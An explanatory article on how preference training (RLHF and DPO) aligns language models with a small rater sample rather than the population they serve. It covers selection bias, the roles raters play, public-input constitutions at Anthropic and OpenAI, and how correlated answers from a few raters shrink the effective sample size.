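# Population alignment and sample alignment: how learning from a limited set of raters can miss the population an AI should serve

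## What it means to align a model with a sample or with a population

A large language model first learns to predict text from a vast body of writing. Its developer then usually trains it on human judgments. People compare responses the model has written, and the training makes the kinds of response they preferred more likely. This second stage, called preference training, strongly influences how the model answers users, including how blunt it is and which requests it refuses.

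The raters who compare a model's responses may number forty or a few thousand, while the system they help to train may serve hundreds of millions of people. So "aligned with human preferences" can mean two things. A model is aligned with a sample when its responses suit the raters whom the developer asked, and with a population when its responses would suit everyone the system is for, if all of them could judge. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, was aligned with a sample. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and acknowledged in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly those contractors and the researchers themselves.

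### How preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is still the dominant method for aligning a model (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). It starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. Suppose a user asks that model, "My friend owes me $200 and hasn't mentioned it. What should I do?" The model writes two responses. Response A tells the user to ask for the money directly, and Response B suggests waiting a while and dropping a hint. A rater reads both and picks one.

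A developer collects many thousands of such choices. For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. If several raters judge the same pair, someone has to decide how to combine their answers, for example by majority vote. Often, though, only one rater judges a pair, as with most of the InstructGPT comparisons.

The choices then serve to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and gives out a single number r. What connects the numbers to the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how people choose:

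Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 50%. A difference of 1 in favour of A raises it to 73%, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95%. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference. Fitting adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log(the probability the network gave to the rater's choice), so a prediction of 73% for A gives a penalty of 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The formula doesn't include the rater's identity. Because r depends only on the prompt and the response, two raters who disagree push the same rewards in opposite directions.

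In the last step the developer trains the language model against the reward model. The language model at this point goes by the name of policy, written π, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × (distance of π from the starting model π₀)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted on, so its rewards mean little if the policy moves far from them. Second, the penalty keeps some variety in the responses, since the policy might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring answer.

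The main contribution of Rafailov and colleagues was a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. It rests on a known solution to the problem above: the best policy takes each response's old probability under π₀, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that for r gives

r(response) = β × log[π(response) / π₀(response)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

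The prompt term is the same for A and B, so it cancels in r(A) − r(B). DPO can therefore put the policy's probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy to the raters' choices in a single step, without reinforcement learning. This makes training much simpler, but DPO still uses the same choices from the same raters and, in its usual form, the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

### Target population, rater pool and sample

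Three groups are easy to confuse. The target population P is everyone whose preferences the system is supposed to reflect. The rater pool Q is everyone the developer could recruit in practice. The sample S is the set of raters who answered.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the comparisons in the Community Alignment dataset came from 3,603 people living in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, all of whom came through a data-labeling platform. The median rater made 67 comparisons. If a developer uses the dataset to train an assistant for adults in those five countries, P is all those adults, over a billion people. Q is the much smaller set who could have taken the job on that platform, and S is the 3,603 who supplied the comparisons.

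Entry into Q is not random, because people have to hear of the platform, own a suitable device and find the pay worth their time, all of which vary with age, schooling and income. For example, in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), researchers recruited speakers of several languages on Prolific, a crowdwork platform, and found that the pool for each language skewed towards a different level of education. They tried to balance the groups, but too few Chinese participants were available to do it at scale.

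To compare these groups one needs a score. Let u(h, x, y) stand for how much person h values response y to prompt x. The population objective is

J(π, P) = the average of u(h, x, y) over people h in P, prompts x, and the responses y that π gives to x

The sample objective J(π, S) is the same average over the raters in S, and J(π, Q) is the average over the pool. For a single pair of responses, a simpler definition is enough. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the population's preference as the probability p that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other, which is the share of the population with that preference.

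*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) argues for averaging people's rewards rather than using, say, the score of the least satisfied person. Only differences in reward affect a person's choices, so choices can't reveal the zero point of each person's scale, which is arbitrary. A rule based on the worst-off person can therefore give a different result when someone's zero point moves, even though nobody's choices have changed. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards (up to a constant) avoids this problem. Equal weights are the natural default, and any others would need a justification. This is a good reason to start from the average, but it doesn't settle whom to average over.

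The definition has two possible problems. The first is that prompts, like raters, are a sample. The InstructGPT prompts came largely from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a test page, most of whom came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. The comparisons below use the same prompts for P, Q and S, so that any difference in score comes from the people. The second is that the definition assumes each person has a settled preference to report, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) disputes. In its experiments on two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, removing the raters with the most inconsistent answers flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the mean rating by 13.2 points. When answers are that unstable, asking more people or choosing them better won't make the answers reflect settled preferences.

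### Splitting the error in two

A developer can measure J(π, S), at least roughly, and would like to know J(π, P). The pool sits between them, so one can add and subtract its score:

J(π, S) − J(π, P) = [J(π, S) − J(π, Q)] + [J(π, Q) − J(π, P)]

The size of a sum is never more than the sizes of its parts added together, which gives

gap between S and P ≤ gap between S and Q + gap between Q and P

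If the developer draws raters at random from the pool, the gap between S and Q is sampling error, an accident of who happened to come up. It shrinks as the number of raters grows. For a single pair of responses, the share of m randomly drawn raters who prefer A is right on average and has variance p(1 − p)/m, so four times as many raters halve the typical error. The gap between Q and P is selection bias. The number m appears nowhere in it, and a developer who recruits the entire pool still has all of it. (The two gaps can have opposite signs and partly cancel, which is why the relation is an upper limit and not an equation.)

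Keeping them apart helps in reading reports of how well a model generalises. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, fitted reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had been fitted on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. The small drop is decent evidence that the reward models had not merely learned the quirks of particular individuals. But the held-out raters belonged to the same hired team, so the test gives evidence about the gap between S and Q. It doesn't measure how far contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, differ from the people who would use the model.

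So far π has been one fixed policy. Training is riskier because it searches through many candidates and keeps the one with the best sample score. That candidate is likely to be one that the raters happen to overrate. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) states formally that once someone picks a candidate for its sample score, that score is no longer an unbiased estimate of its population score.

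One can still limit the damage, provided that the gap is small for every candidate at once. Let Δ be the largest gap between J(π, S) and J(π, P) over all candidate policies. Let π₁ be the candidate that is best on the sample and π₂ the one that is best for the population. Then:

- J(π₁, P) ≥ J(π₁, S) − Δ, because no candidate's two scores differ by more than Δ.
- J(π₁, S) ≥ J(π₂, S), because π₁ is the best on the sample.
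- J(π₂, S) ≥ J(π₂, P) − Δ, for the same reason as in the first line.

Combining these inequalities gives J(π₁, P) ≥ J(π₂, P) − 2Δ. The policy that scores best with the raters therefore scores at most 2Δ below the best policy for the population, where Δ is the largest gap between a policy's scores with the two groups. Suppose π₂ scores 0.60 with the population and 0.57 with the raters, while π₁ scores 0.55 with the population and 0.59 with the raters. The largest gap is 0.04. Training picks π₁, which scores 0.05 lower than π₂ with the population, within the limit of 0.08.

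The actual loss is often smaller than the limit. If the raters score every candidate 0.04 higher than the population would, Δ is 0.04, but the ranking of the candidates is unchanged and the loss is zero. The harm comes from raters who differ from the population about which candidates are better. Qiu proves a guarantee of this 2Δ form for yes-or-no questions, with a formula for how many judgments it takes. His theorem assumes that the judgments come at random from the population itself, so the gap between Q and P is zero.

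### Combining the answers

Even a perfect sample would leave a further problem. J(π, S) is an average of what people value, but training uses only their choices, fits one reward to all of them, and maximises that reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes RLHF as in effect constructing a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain everybody's choices together, and then optimising for that user. A policy that pleases this user need not please the real people on average. The paper's results concern the limit of unlimited comparisons, where there is no sampling error. Some definitions do not separate this problem from sampling problems. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025), for example, calls a policy ε-representative when the population's average valuation of it lies within ε of the reward model's estimate. A large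 ε could come from too few raters, the wrong raters or a poor way of combining their choices, and each of these needs a different remedy.

The question about the $200 illustrates all three. Suppose 52% of the target population prefer response A (ask for the money) and 48% prefer response B (wait and hint), and assume for now that everyone cares equally. A is then slightly better for the population.

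A sample can misrepresent the population because it includes too few people. If the developer draws 101 raters at random from the whole population, most of them will favour B in about 34% of draws. With 1,001 raters, this happens in about 10% of draws.

When the rater pool differs from the population, adding raters can make the wrong answer nearly certain. Suppose 70% of the population have no university degree and 58% of them prefer A, while only 38% of the 30% with a degree do. Overall, 52% of the population prefer A. If 70% of the rater pool have a degree instead, only 44% of the pool prefer A. A random draw of 101 raters from this pool still produces a majority for A about 11% of the time, but with 1,001 raters that happens less than once in 10,000 draws.

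**A wrong way of combining.** This time the developer asks everybody, and the count is exactly 52 to 48. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that into a reward difference of 0.08. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained policy gives A 69% of the time when β is 0.1, and 99.97% of the time when β is 0.01. With no penalty it always gives A, a result that *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) derives for any majority, however slim. Whether that is a mistake depends on the objective. Always giving A does maximise the average here, because it suits 52% of people where a coin toss would suit 50%. Anyone who thinks that responses should mirror the spread of opinion will object that 48% of the population never get the answer they prefer. (On factual questions hardly anyone wants that mirror. As Rafailov and colleagues note, a misconception that half the public believes shouldn't turn up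 in half the answers.)

If people don't all care equally, A can also be the wrong choice by the average. Suppose the 52% are nearly indifferent and each gain 1 point from getting A instead of B, while the 48% each lose 4 points. A then lowers the population's average by 0.48 × 4 − 0.52 × 1 = 1.4 points. If people simply pick the response they prefer, the count is still 52 to 48, and training still favours A. In practice, people who care less probably waver more, so their choices partly reflect how strongly they feel. Gölz and colleagues include this wavering in their model and prove that even then, when each person supplies a single comparison, every method of combining the answers falls short of the best average on some populations, however many people answer.

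## Which population counts and what authority raters have

The gap between raters and the population can't be measured until someone specifies the population, and developers often don't. One sentence in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) mentions both "all of humanity" and "all the people we serve", although billions of people have never used an OpenAI product. A sample that matches one of these groups could badly misrepresent the other.

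### Candidates for the target population

Suppose a company sells an assistant in two countries, X and Y. Users sometimes ask it to judge a private person's character from their public posts. The company can let the assistant write the judgment (option A) or have it decline (option B). Country X has 100 million adults, 40 million of them users. Country Y has 300 million adults, 30 million of them users. In X, 70% of users and 40% of other adults prefer A. In Y, 50% of users and 30% of other adults do.

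The company asks 1,000 randomly chosen adults of X. Suppose 52% of them favor A, exactly the same share as among all adults of X.

| Target population | Size | True share for A | Error of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current users in both countries | 70 million | 61% | 9 points too low |
| Adults in X | 100 million | 52% | none |
| Adults in both countries | 400 million | 37% | 15 points too high |

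With 1,000 people, the typical sampling error is 1.6 points, so chance can't explain gaps of 9 or 15 points. The survey is an excellent sample of the adults of X, but it would lead the company to choose A when 63% of adults in the two countries prefer B.

Each choice of population has advantages. Users know the product and are easy for the company to reach, but the model's existing behavior partly determines who they are, since people who dislike it tend to leave. The citizens of one country share a legal system, and their census gives the developer figures to check a sample against. Humanity fits OpenAI's stated mission best, but there is no list of all people to sample from, and a survey in any one language excludes most of them.

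A fourth candidate, everyone affected, is missing from the table because its membership changes with the request. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt from a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The manager is the user, while the women who might apply never see the conversation, and a sample of users includes them only if they also use the assistant. They also have more at stake than most people, which makes it harder to defend counting everyone equally. Everyone affected is probably the most defensible population in principle and the hardest to sample.

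Researchers often choose a population for convenience. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, say they worked with the US public partly because several of them lived in the United States and knew it well. That is a good reason to start there, provided nobody presents the result as the view of humanity. A study can also name a target population and still include raters from outside it. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, target US adults and match a panel of 145 raters to US figures for age, religion, education and four other attributes. But they select the panel from an international pool, and it contains raters from several countries. A rater abroad who has the same age, religion and education as an American may still want something quite different from the model.

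### Extension, evidence and authority

All of this assumes that raters are there to represent somebody. Coyne argues that representation is only one role raters can have, and that developers seldom say which role they intend.

Under what Coyne calls the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Raters should answer as they think the designers would, and a designer who disagrees with a rating can overrule it. Coyne classes InstructGPT under this model because its researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases and screened applicants for agreement with the researchers' own ratings.

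Under the evidence model, raters tell the designers something the designers don't know. It may be a fact about the world, such as whether a dose of a drug is safe, or about a community, such as whether its members find a word offensive. A designer who ignores such evidence is reasoning badly.

If raters have authority, their decision counts because of who they are, even if the designers think it is mistaken. Coyne doubts that a single rater could have this authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed to let them decide. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

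The choice of role settles much of the practical design:

| Role of the raters | Representative sample needed? | Whom to choose | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | No | People who reproduce the designers' judgments | As error, to correct or outvote |
| Evidence about the world | No | People with relevant knowledge or experience | As error around a true answer, so a majority verdict can do |
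| Evidence about a community's views | Usually | A cross-section of the community, or people who know its views well | As the finding itself, so keep the percentages |
| Authority | Yes | A random, representative group | By a fair rule of decision, which needs its own moral defence |

In the earlier example of the friend who owes $200, raters split 52 to 48 in favor of asking directly (response A). If the raters extend the designers' judgment, the count hardly matters, because the designers could compare the two responses and decide. If there were a correct answer and each of 1,001 raters independently had a 52% chance of finding it, the majority would be right about 90% of the time, so following it would make sense. If the aim is to learn what a community thinks, the 52% figure is the result, and a dataset that records only "A won" omits it. If the raters have authority, a vote can settle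 the matter for A, although a group that always loses such votes has much stronger grounds for complaint than one that sometimes wins. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify when the same people vote on many issues, because those who lose on one can win on others.

A representative sample is also different from a diverse one. Suppose a developer wants to know which responses could do harm, and people from a group making up 1% of the population would notice harms that others miss. A random sample of 40 people has a 67% chance of including nobody from that group. To gather evidence about harm, the developer should recruit more of them than their share of the population. Doing the same on a panel with authority would give them extra votes, which needs a separate argument.

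Some of these roles conflict. Screening raters for agreement with the designers makes sense under extension, but raters chosen that way can't be said to speak for the public. Coyne worries about companies that say the public has authority but keep control themselves, because raters then seem to share the blame for harmful outputs even though the company made the real decisions. Vague instructions also confuse the roles, though less deliberately. The InstructGPT raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a rater could reasonably have read this as a question about company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Raters who read it differently will disagree even if they hold identical values.

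### Should the raters be experts?

A laboratory can argue that it shouldn't use representative raters. Most people don't know whether a dose is safe, and a majority vote among them may be wrong more often than a single rater. If each of 101 independent raters has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

Expertise could matter for questions of value too. A rater sees one conversation, while the company has to set a rule for millions. OpenAI gives this as a reason for not simply adopting its survey participants' preferences, because a permissive rule can look harmless in a single conversation and still enable large-scale manipulation. Trained raters can learn a rule that accounts for this and apply it consistently. Coyne adds that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to customers, and that keeping decisions with the designers makes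 it clear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Much of this is right, and Coyne himself would leave tone largely to the company and questions of dosage to people who can answer them. But expertise can't settle a trade-off. A pharmacologist knows which dose is dangerous, but that gives her no special authority to decide whether an assistant should tell an adult who asks. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Although the question has a factual answer, whether to refuse is a political choice that affects the whole public. On such questions, training teaches raters the company's view, so making their ratings consistent means applying the view of a few employees to everybody.

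The argument from scale is the best one on the laboratory's side, but it shows only that representatives need information, time and expert advice before they decide, not that someone else should decide for them. A company that hands a question to a panel can still take responsibility for its choice of panel, question and voting rule. Governments do something similar when they set up independent agencies.

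Coyne therefore recommends using different raters and instructions for different kinds of question, instead of having a single pool judge "harmlessness" in general. This costs more, and someone must still decide how much each kind of judgment counts when they conflict. He admits this problem is unsolved, though any method that trains on a single reward also has it.

### Two attempts to bring in the public

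Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an early experiment in giving the public authority over a model's rules. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) quotes the invitation to participants, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which plainly offers them a part in the decision.

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, aiming for a representative spread of age, gender, income and region, but not race, which the company's tools didn't allow them to include. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data. They expected the filter to introduce little bias, citing a March 2023 survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But if only 58% had heard of it, the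 filter could have excluded a large part of the public. Strictly speaking, the sample represented US adults who already knew something about generative AI.

The participants used Polis, a website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, hateful or nonsensical statements, and those that training could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Each remaining statement had at most about 139 votes on average, so the opinion behind a given rule comes from far fewer people than the 1,002 who took part.

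To choose among the 275, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and scored each statement by

group-aware consensus = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

The score multiplies the support rates of the two groups, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72. This rule protects minorities. Suppose group 1 has 80% of the participants and 95% of its members agree with a statement, while group 2 splits evenly. Overall support is 86%, but the score is only 0.475.

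The researchers chose the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, the list of principles it used to train its Claude models. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. This put the threshold at 0.723, so the statement with 90% and 80% support would just have missed it. Matching the lengths made the two constitutions easier to compare, but the cut-off wasn't based on what the public wanted. The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions of the form "Choose the response that…". Sana and colleagues count 75 clauses in the finished document, which they use to test other trained models.

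About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's own. The public constitution puts more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and it more often describes what a model should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution using Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model, instead of human raters, compares responses by applying written principles. Everything else was the same for both models, including the ordinary human ratings that taught them to be helpful, so the public's rules governed only part of the training.

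The two models scored almost identically in mathematics and general knowledge. On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question is ambiguous, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. Hired US raters found no significant difference in helpfulness, but they preferred the standard model on harmlessness by 22 Elo points, which amounts to winning about 53% of comparisons. (The results table labels this row "harmfulness", but the text treats it as harmlessness.) When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, and the standard model refused to answer.

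The public model's answers to opinion-poll questions were 2 to 3 points less similar to those of American political groups than the standard model's were, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the public model more often declined to give a political opinion. If so, it did roughly what the public asked for. People who want an impartial assistant don't want one that shares the average voter's opinions, so a model that follows their wishes will score lower on a test of resemblance.

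OpenAI's survey, published on 27 August 2025, asked people about responses instead of rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on contentious subjects, ranking four responses to each prompt and explaining their ranking. About a third lived in the United States, which has some 4% of the world's population, and everyone had to be able to read English. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with that model about 80% of the time, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec, which makes the 80%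 weaker support for the Spec than it seems.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed edits, partly by hand and partly with a reasoning model, and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, deferred some and set others aside. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, OpenAI clarified the Spec's wording on political content and deferred changes on tailored political content and erotica. In its explanation, OpenAI cited matters that the participants had no chance to weigh, such as children's safety and emotional reliance on the model when they judged erotica.

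According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, public feedback is one of the inputs, and staff from across its departments approve the final text. In Coyne's terms, the survey participants supplied evidence about people's views, and OpenAI kept the authority. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the survey's limitations. But a representative sample is usually needed even when participants only supply evidence about a population's views, and this sample was diverse but not representative of OpenAI's users or of humanity.

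### Asking for principles instead of comparisons

Anthropic's participants voted on general rules, while OpenAI's ranked particular responses. A developer can learn different things from these two tasks, even when the same people do both.

People agree more easily on principles than on specific cases. In the Anthropic exercise, votes on the typical statement were lopsided. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of common ground between partisans, but it may also reflect how general the statements were. Suppose 90% of a perfectly representative sample endorse "give honest, direct advice" and 90% endorse "help people protect their friendships". For the user whose friend owes $200, the first principle favours asking for the money and the second favours dropping a hint. The votes don't show which principle should take priority in this case. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the constitution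 left such conflicts to the model. The model's final behaviour can therefore miss the population's preference even if the sample had no selection bias and almost no sampling error.

A comparison forces the rater to make the trade-off but doesn't record the reason. Someone who chose the hint may have liked its tone or length. One rule also applies to all the situations that users bring, whereas a developer needs very many comparisons to cover them, so each comparison gets few raters. OpenAI's data have about 17 people per prompt, which gives a typical error of 12 percentage points on an evenly split question. With 139 votes on a principle, the error is about 4 points. Outsiders can also read and dispute written rules, which OpenAI gives as one reason for having detailed rules.

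*CoVal*, which OpenAI researchers released in January 2026, tries something in between. Participants in the 2025 survey had also written and rated criteria for each prompt, such as "give arguments on both sides" for a question about universal basic income. A rating of +10 meant that a response should certainly do this, and −10 that it should certainly avoid it. Hitzig and colleagues kept about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They also made a short version with up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt, which they warn often reflects the dominant views in the pool. The full version makes conflicts easy to see, such as one about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, where some participants wanted no religious commentary and others wanted the Islamic context.

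The researchers then asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries, to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. Because the criteria predict the crowd's average preferences considerably better than an individual's, they are much more useful for setting a default than for predicting what a particular user wants.

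A developer can ask the people it consulted whether the result is what they meant. Huang and colleagues hired raters to judge their finished model instead of asking the members of the public who had written its rules. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals for its Spec, and says its interpretation of their answers may therefore not match their intent.

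## Sampling error when a few raters supply many comparisons

The number of people behind a preference dataset often matters more than the number of comparisons, which is how developers usually describe it. Suppose a lottery picked 40 raters from the whole population, so that there was no selection bias. 40,000 comparisons from those raters would still give far less information about the population than one comparison each from 40,000 people picked the same way.

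This is because one person's answers resemble each other. A rater who likes blunt advice will probably choose the response that tells the user to ask for the $200, and the blunt response again when another user asks about a noisy neighbour. After a few hundred comparisons the developer knows her taste well, and further ones mostly confirm it.

### The variance of an average

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer blunt advice to a gentle hint, averaged over many prompts. It draws n raters at random and gives each of them m comparisons, all on different prompts. An answer counts as 1 if the rater picks the blunt response and as 0 if she picks the hint. Each answer then has three parts:

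answer = μ + a + e

Here μ is the population's average, which the developer wants to know. The term a is the rater's personal deviation from that average, which is the same in all her answers. The term e is whatever varies from one of her answers to the next, such as the prompt or her mood. Let B be the variance of a (between raters), W the variance of e (within a rater's answers), and V their sum. The intraclass correlation is

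ρ = B / (B + W)

or the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between raters. The variance of the overall average follows in three steps:

- One rater's average over m answers has variance B + W/m, because her personal deviation doesn't average out.
- The average over n independent raters has variance (B + W/m) / n.
- Substituting B = ρV and W = (1 − ρ)V turns this into (V / nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

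If all nm answers came from different people, the variance would be V / nm. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of answers by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

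effective sample size = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

As m grows, this number approaches n/ρ but never exceeds it. Once the raters have answered enough questions, only new raters can add much.

Take 40 raters with 1,000 comparisons each, a team about as large as the one behind InstructGPT, and let ρ be 0.1. The design effect is 100.9, so the 40,000 comparisons are worth about 396 independent answers. On an evenly split question the typical error is 2.5 percentage points, ten times what the developer would calculate by treating every comparison as independent. Doubling everyone's workload raises the effective sample size from 396 to 398. If 1,000 raters make 40 comparisons each instead, the total is still 40,000, but it's now worth about 8,160 independent answers and the typical error falls to about half a point. (New raters usually cost more than extra comparisons from existing ones, so the cheapest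 design isn't simply the one with the most people.)

The formula assumes that every rater makes the same number of comparisons. When they don't, using the average number for m is a reasonable approximation, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. This approximation overstates the effective sample size when a few raters make most of the comparisons. Suppose 10 of the 40 raters make 3,100 comparisons each and the other 30 make 300 each. The average number per rater is still 1,000, but the exact calculation gives an effective sample size of about 161 instead of 396, because the average across all comparisons depends mostly on the tastes of ten people.

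These numbers determine how small a difference a team can detect. Lee (2026) calculates in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that it takes about 2.63/δ² independent judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level, where δ is the distance of the majority's share from one half. Forty raters with ρ = 0.1 are never worth more than 400 independent answers, so the narrowest split they can reliably detect is about 58 to 42. The 1,000 raters with 40 comparisons each could detect a split slightly narrower than 52 to 48.

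Many real differences between models are about this small. Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of anonymous models, and in six of them the winner's share was within 10 percentage points of one half. Reliably detecting the difference in a typical one of those six pairs would take about 500 independent judgments. Lee also tested whether judgments on the same prompt were correlated, and found almost no effect on the error, but did not test for correlation among judgments by the same person.

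### Measured values of ρ

The comparison between 40 and 1,000 raters assumed ρ = 0.1. Published measurements of ρ for the raters who train commercial models are hard to find. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) states that the intraclass correlation among RLHF annotators "has not been directly measured". The paper means the correlation among workers who share an employer and working conditions, but almost as little is known about the correlation within one rater's answers. The closest evidence comes from studies that asked people to evaluate finished models.

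One of these studies, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has a reasonably large sample of 530 people, who had all rated language models two years earlier for the PRISM dataset. Each participant had four conversations, each with four models side by side. In each conversation, participants first picked the best of four opening responses, then talked to all four models and rated them from 0 to 100. The value of ρ was between 0.22 and 0.25 for the ratings, depending on how the researchers handled technical errors. It was only 0.06 for the opening choice, which they analysed as whether a participant picked one particular model, whose instructions included a description of that participant.

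A likely reason for the difference is that ratings also reflect how generously people use the scale. Some people give 80 to everything they find acceptable, while others give 55. These habits raise ρ for ratings, but they cancel when one compares two models that the same people rated. They don't affect choices, so the lower figure is the better guide for preference training. Even that figure may be slightly too high for the formula above, since the researchers calculated it on the log-odds scale. It is about 0.03 when roughly converted to the scale of yes-or-no answers.

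ρ can be higher for matters of taste. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology at one university read 60 pairs of short stories by different models and picked the better story in each pair. The variance between readers in their overall preference implies a ρ of 0.06 to 0.15 on the log-odds scale, or very roughly 0.05 to 0.12 for the choices themselves. These estimates are shaky because there were only seven readers, but they suggest that 0.1 isn't an unreasonable assumption for questions of taste.

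In the same study, the seven readers preferred stories by GPT-5 to stories by GPT-4o, an older model, in 60 to 63% of comparisons. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the pairs of stories but kept the same readers, GPT-5 came out ahead in at least 99.9% of the resamples. When the analysis also allowed for the chance that other readers would have different tastes, the preference was no longer statistically significant. The data were good evidence of what these seven people would think of more stories by the same models, but weak evidence of what anyone else would think.

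How much a team is worth depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Where the value comes from | 40 raters × 1,000 comparisons | 1,000 raters × 40 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raters with identical tastes | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.03 | PRISM-X choices, roughly converted | 1,290 | 18,400 |
| 0.1 | The worked example | 396 | 8,160 |
| 0.24 | PRISM-X ratings | 166 | 3,860 |

Even the lowest measured value leaves the 40 raters with about 3% of their nominal sample.

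ρ also depends on which average is being estimated, so a dataset has no single ρ. Raters hardly differ in preferring a correct sum to an incorrect one, so ρ is close to zero and using a small team does no harm. People differ consistently on how readily a model should refuse, or whether it should be blunt, so ρ will be higher for those questions. The same 40,000 comparisons can therefore have a smaller effective sample size for questions about refusal or bluntness than for questions about arithmetic.

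Inconsistency within a rater lowers ρ. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* identified 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave scores 15 to 90 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. The search was for gaps of at least 15 points, so these cases show that such inconsistencies occur, not how common they are. Collecting more answers from the same person helps average out this noise, but it can't average out that person's taste.

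Researchers who ignore the correlation between a rater's answers become overconfident in their results. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated tests between two models using a dataset in which the same raters judged batches of 20 social media comments. One simulated model reproduced human judgments and the other had 30% of its judgments scrambled, so a good test should detect a difference. When the simulation treated a rater's answers to different comments as unrelated, 500 ratings were enough to find a significant difference in accuracy. When it kept each rater's batch together, 2,500 were needed. The increase may be less than fivefold, because the researchers tested nothing between 1,000 and 2,500 ratings. On three of the eight measures, the required number of ratings only doubled.

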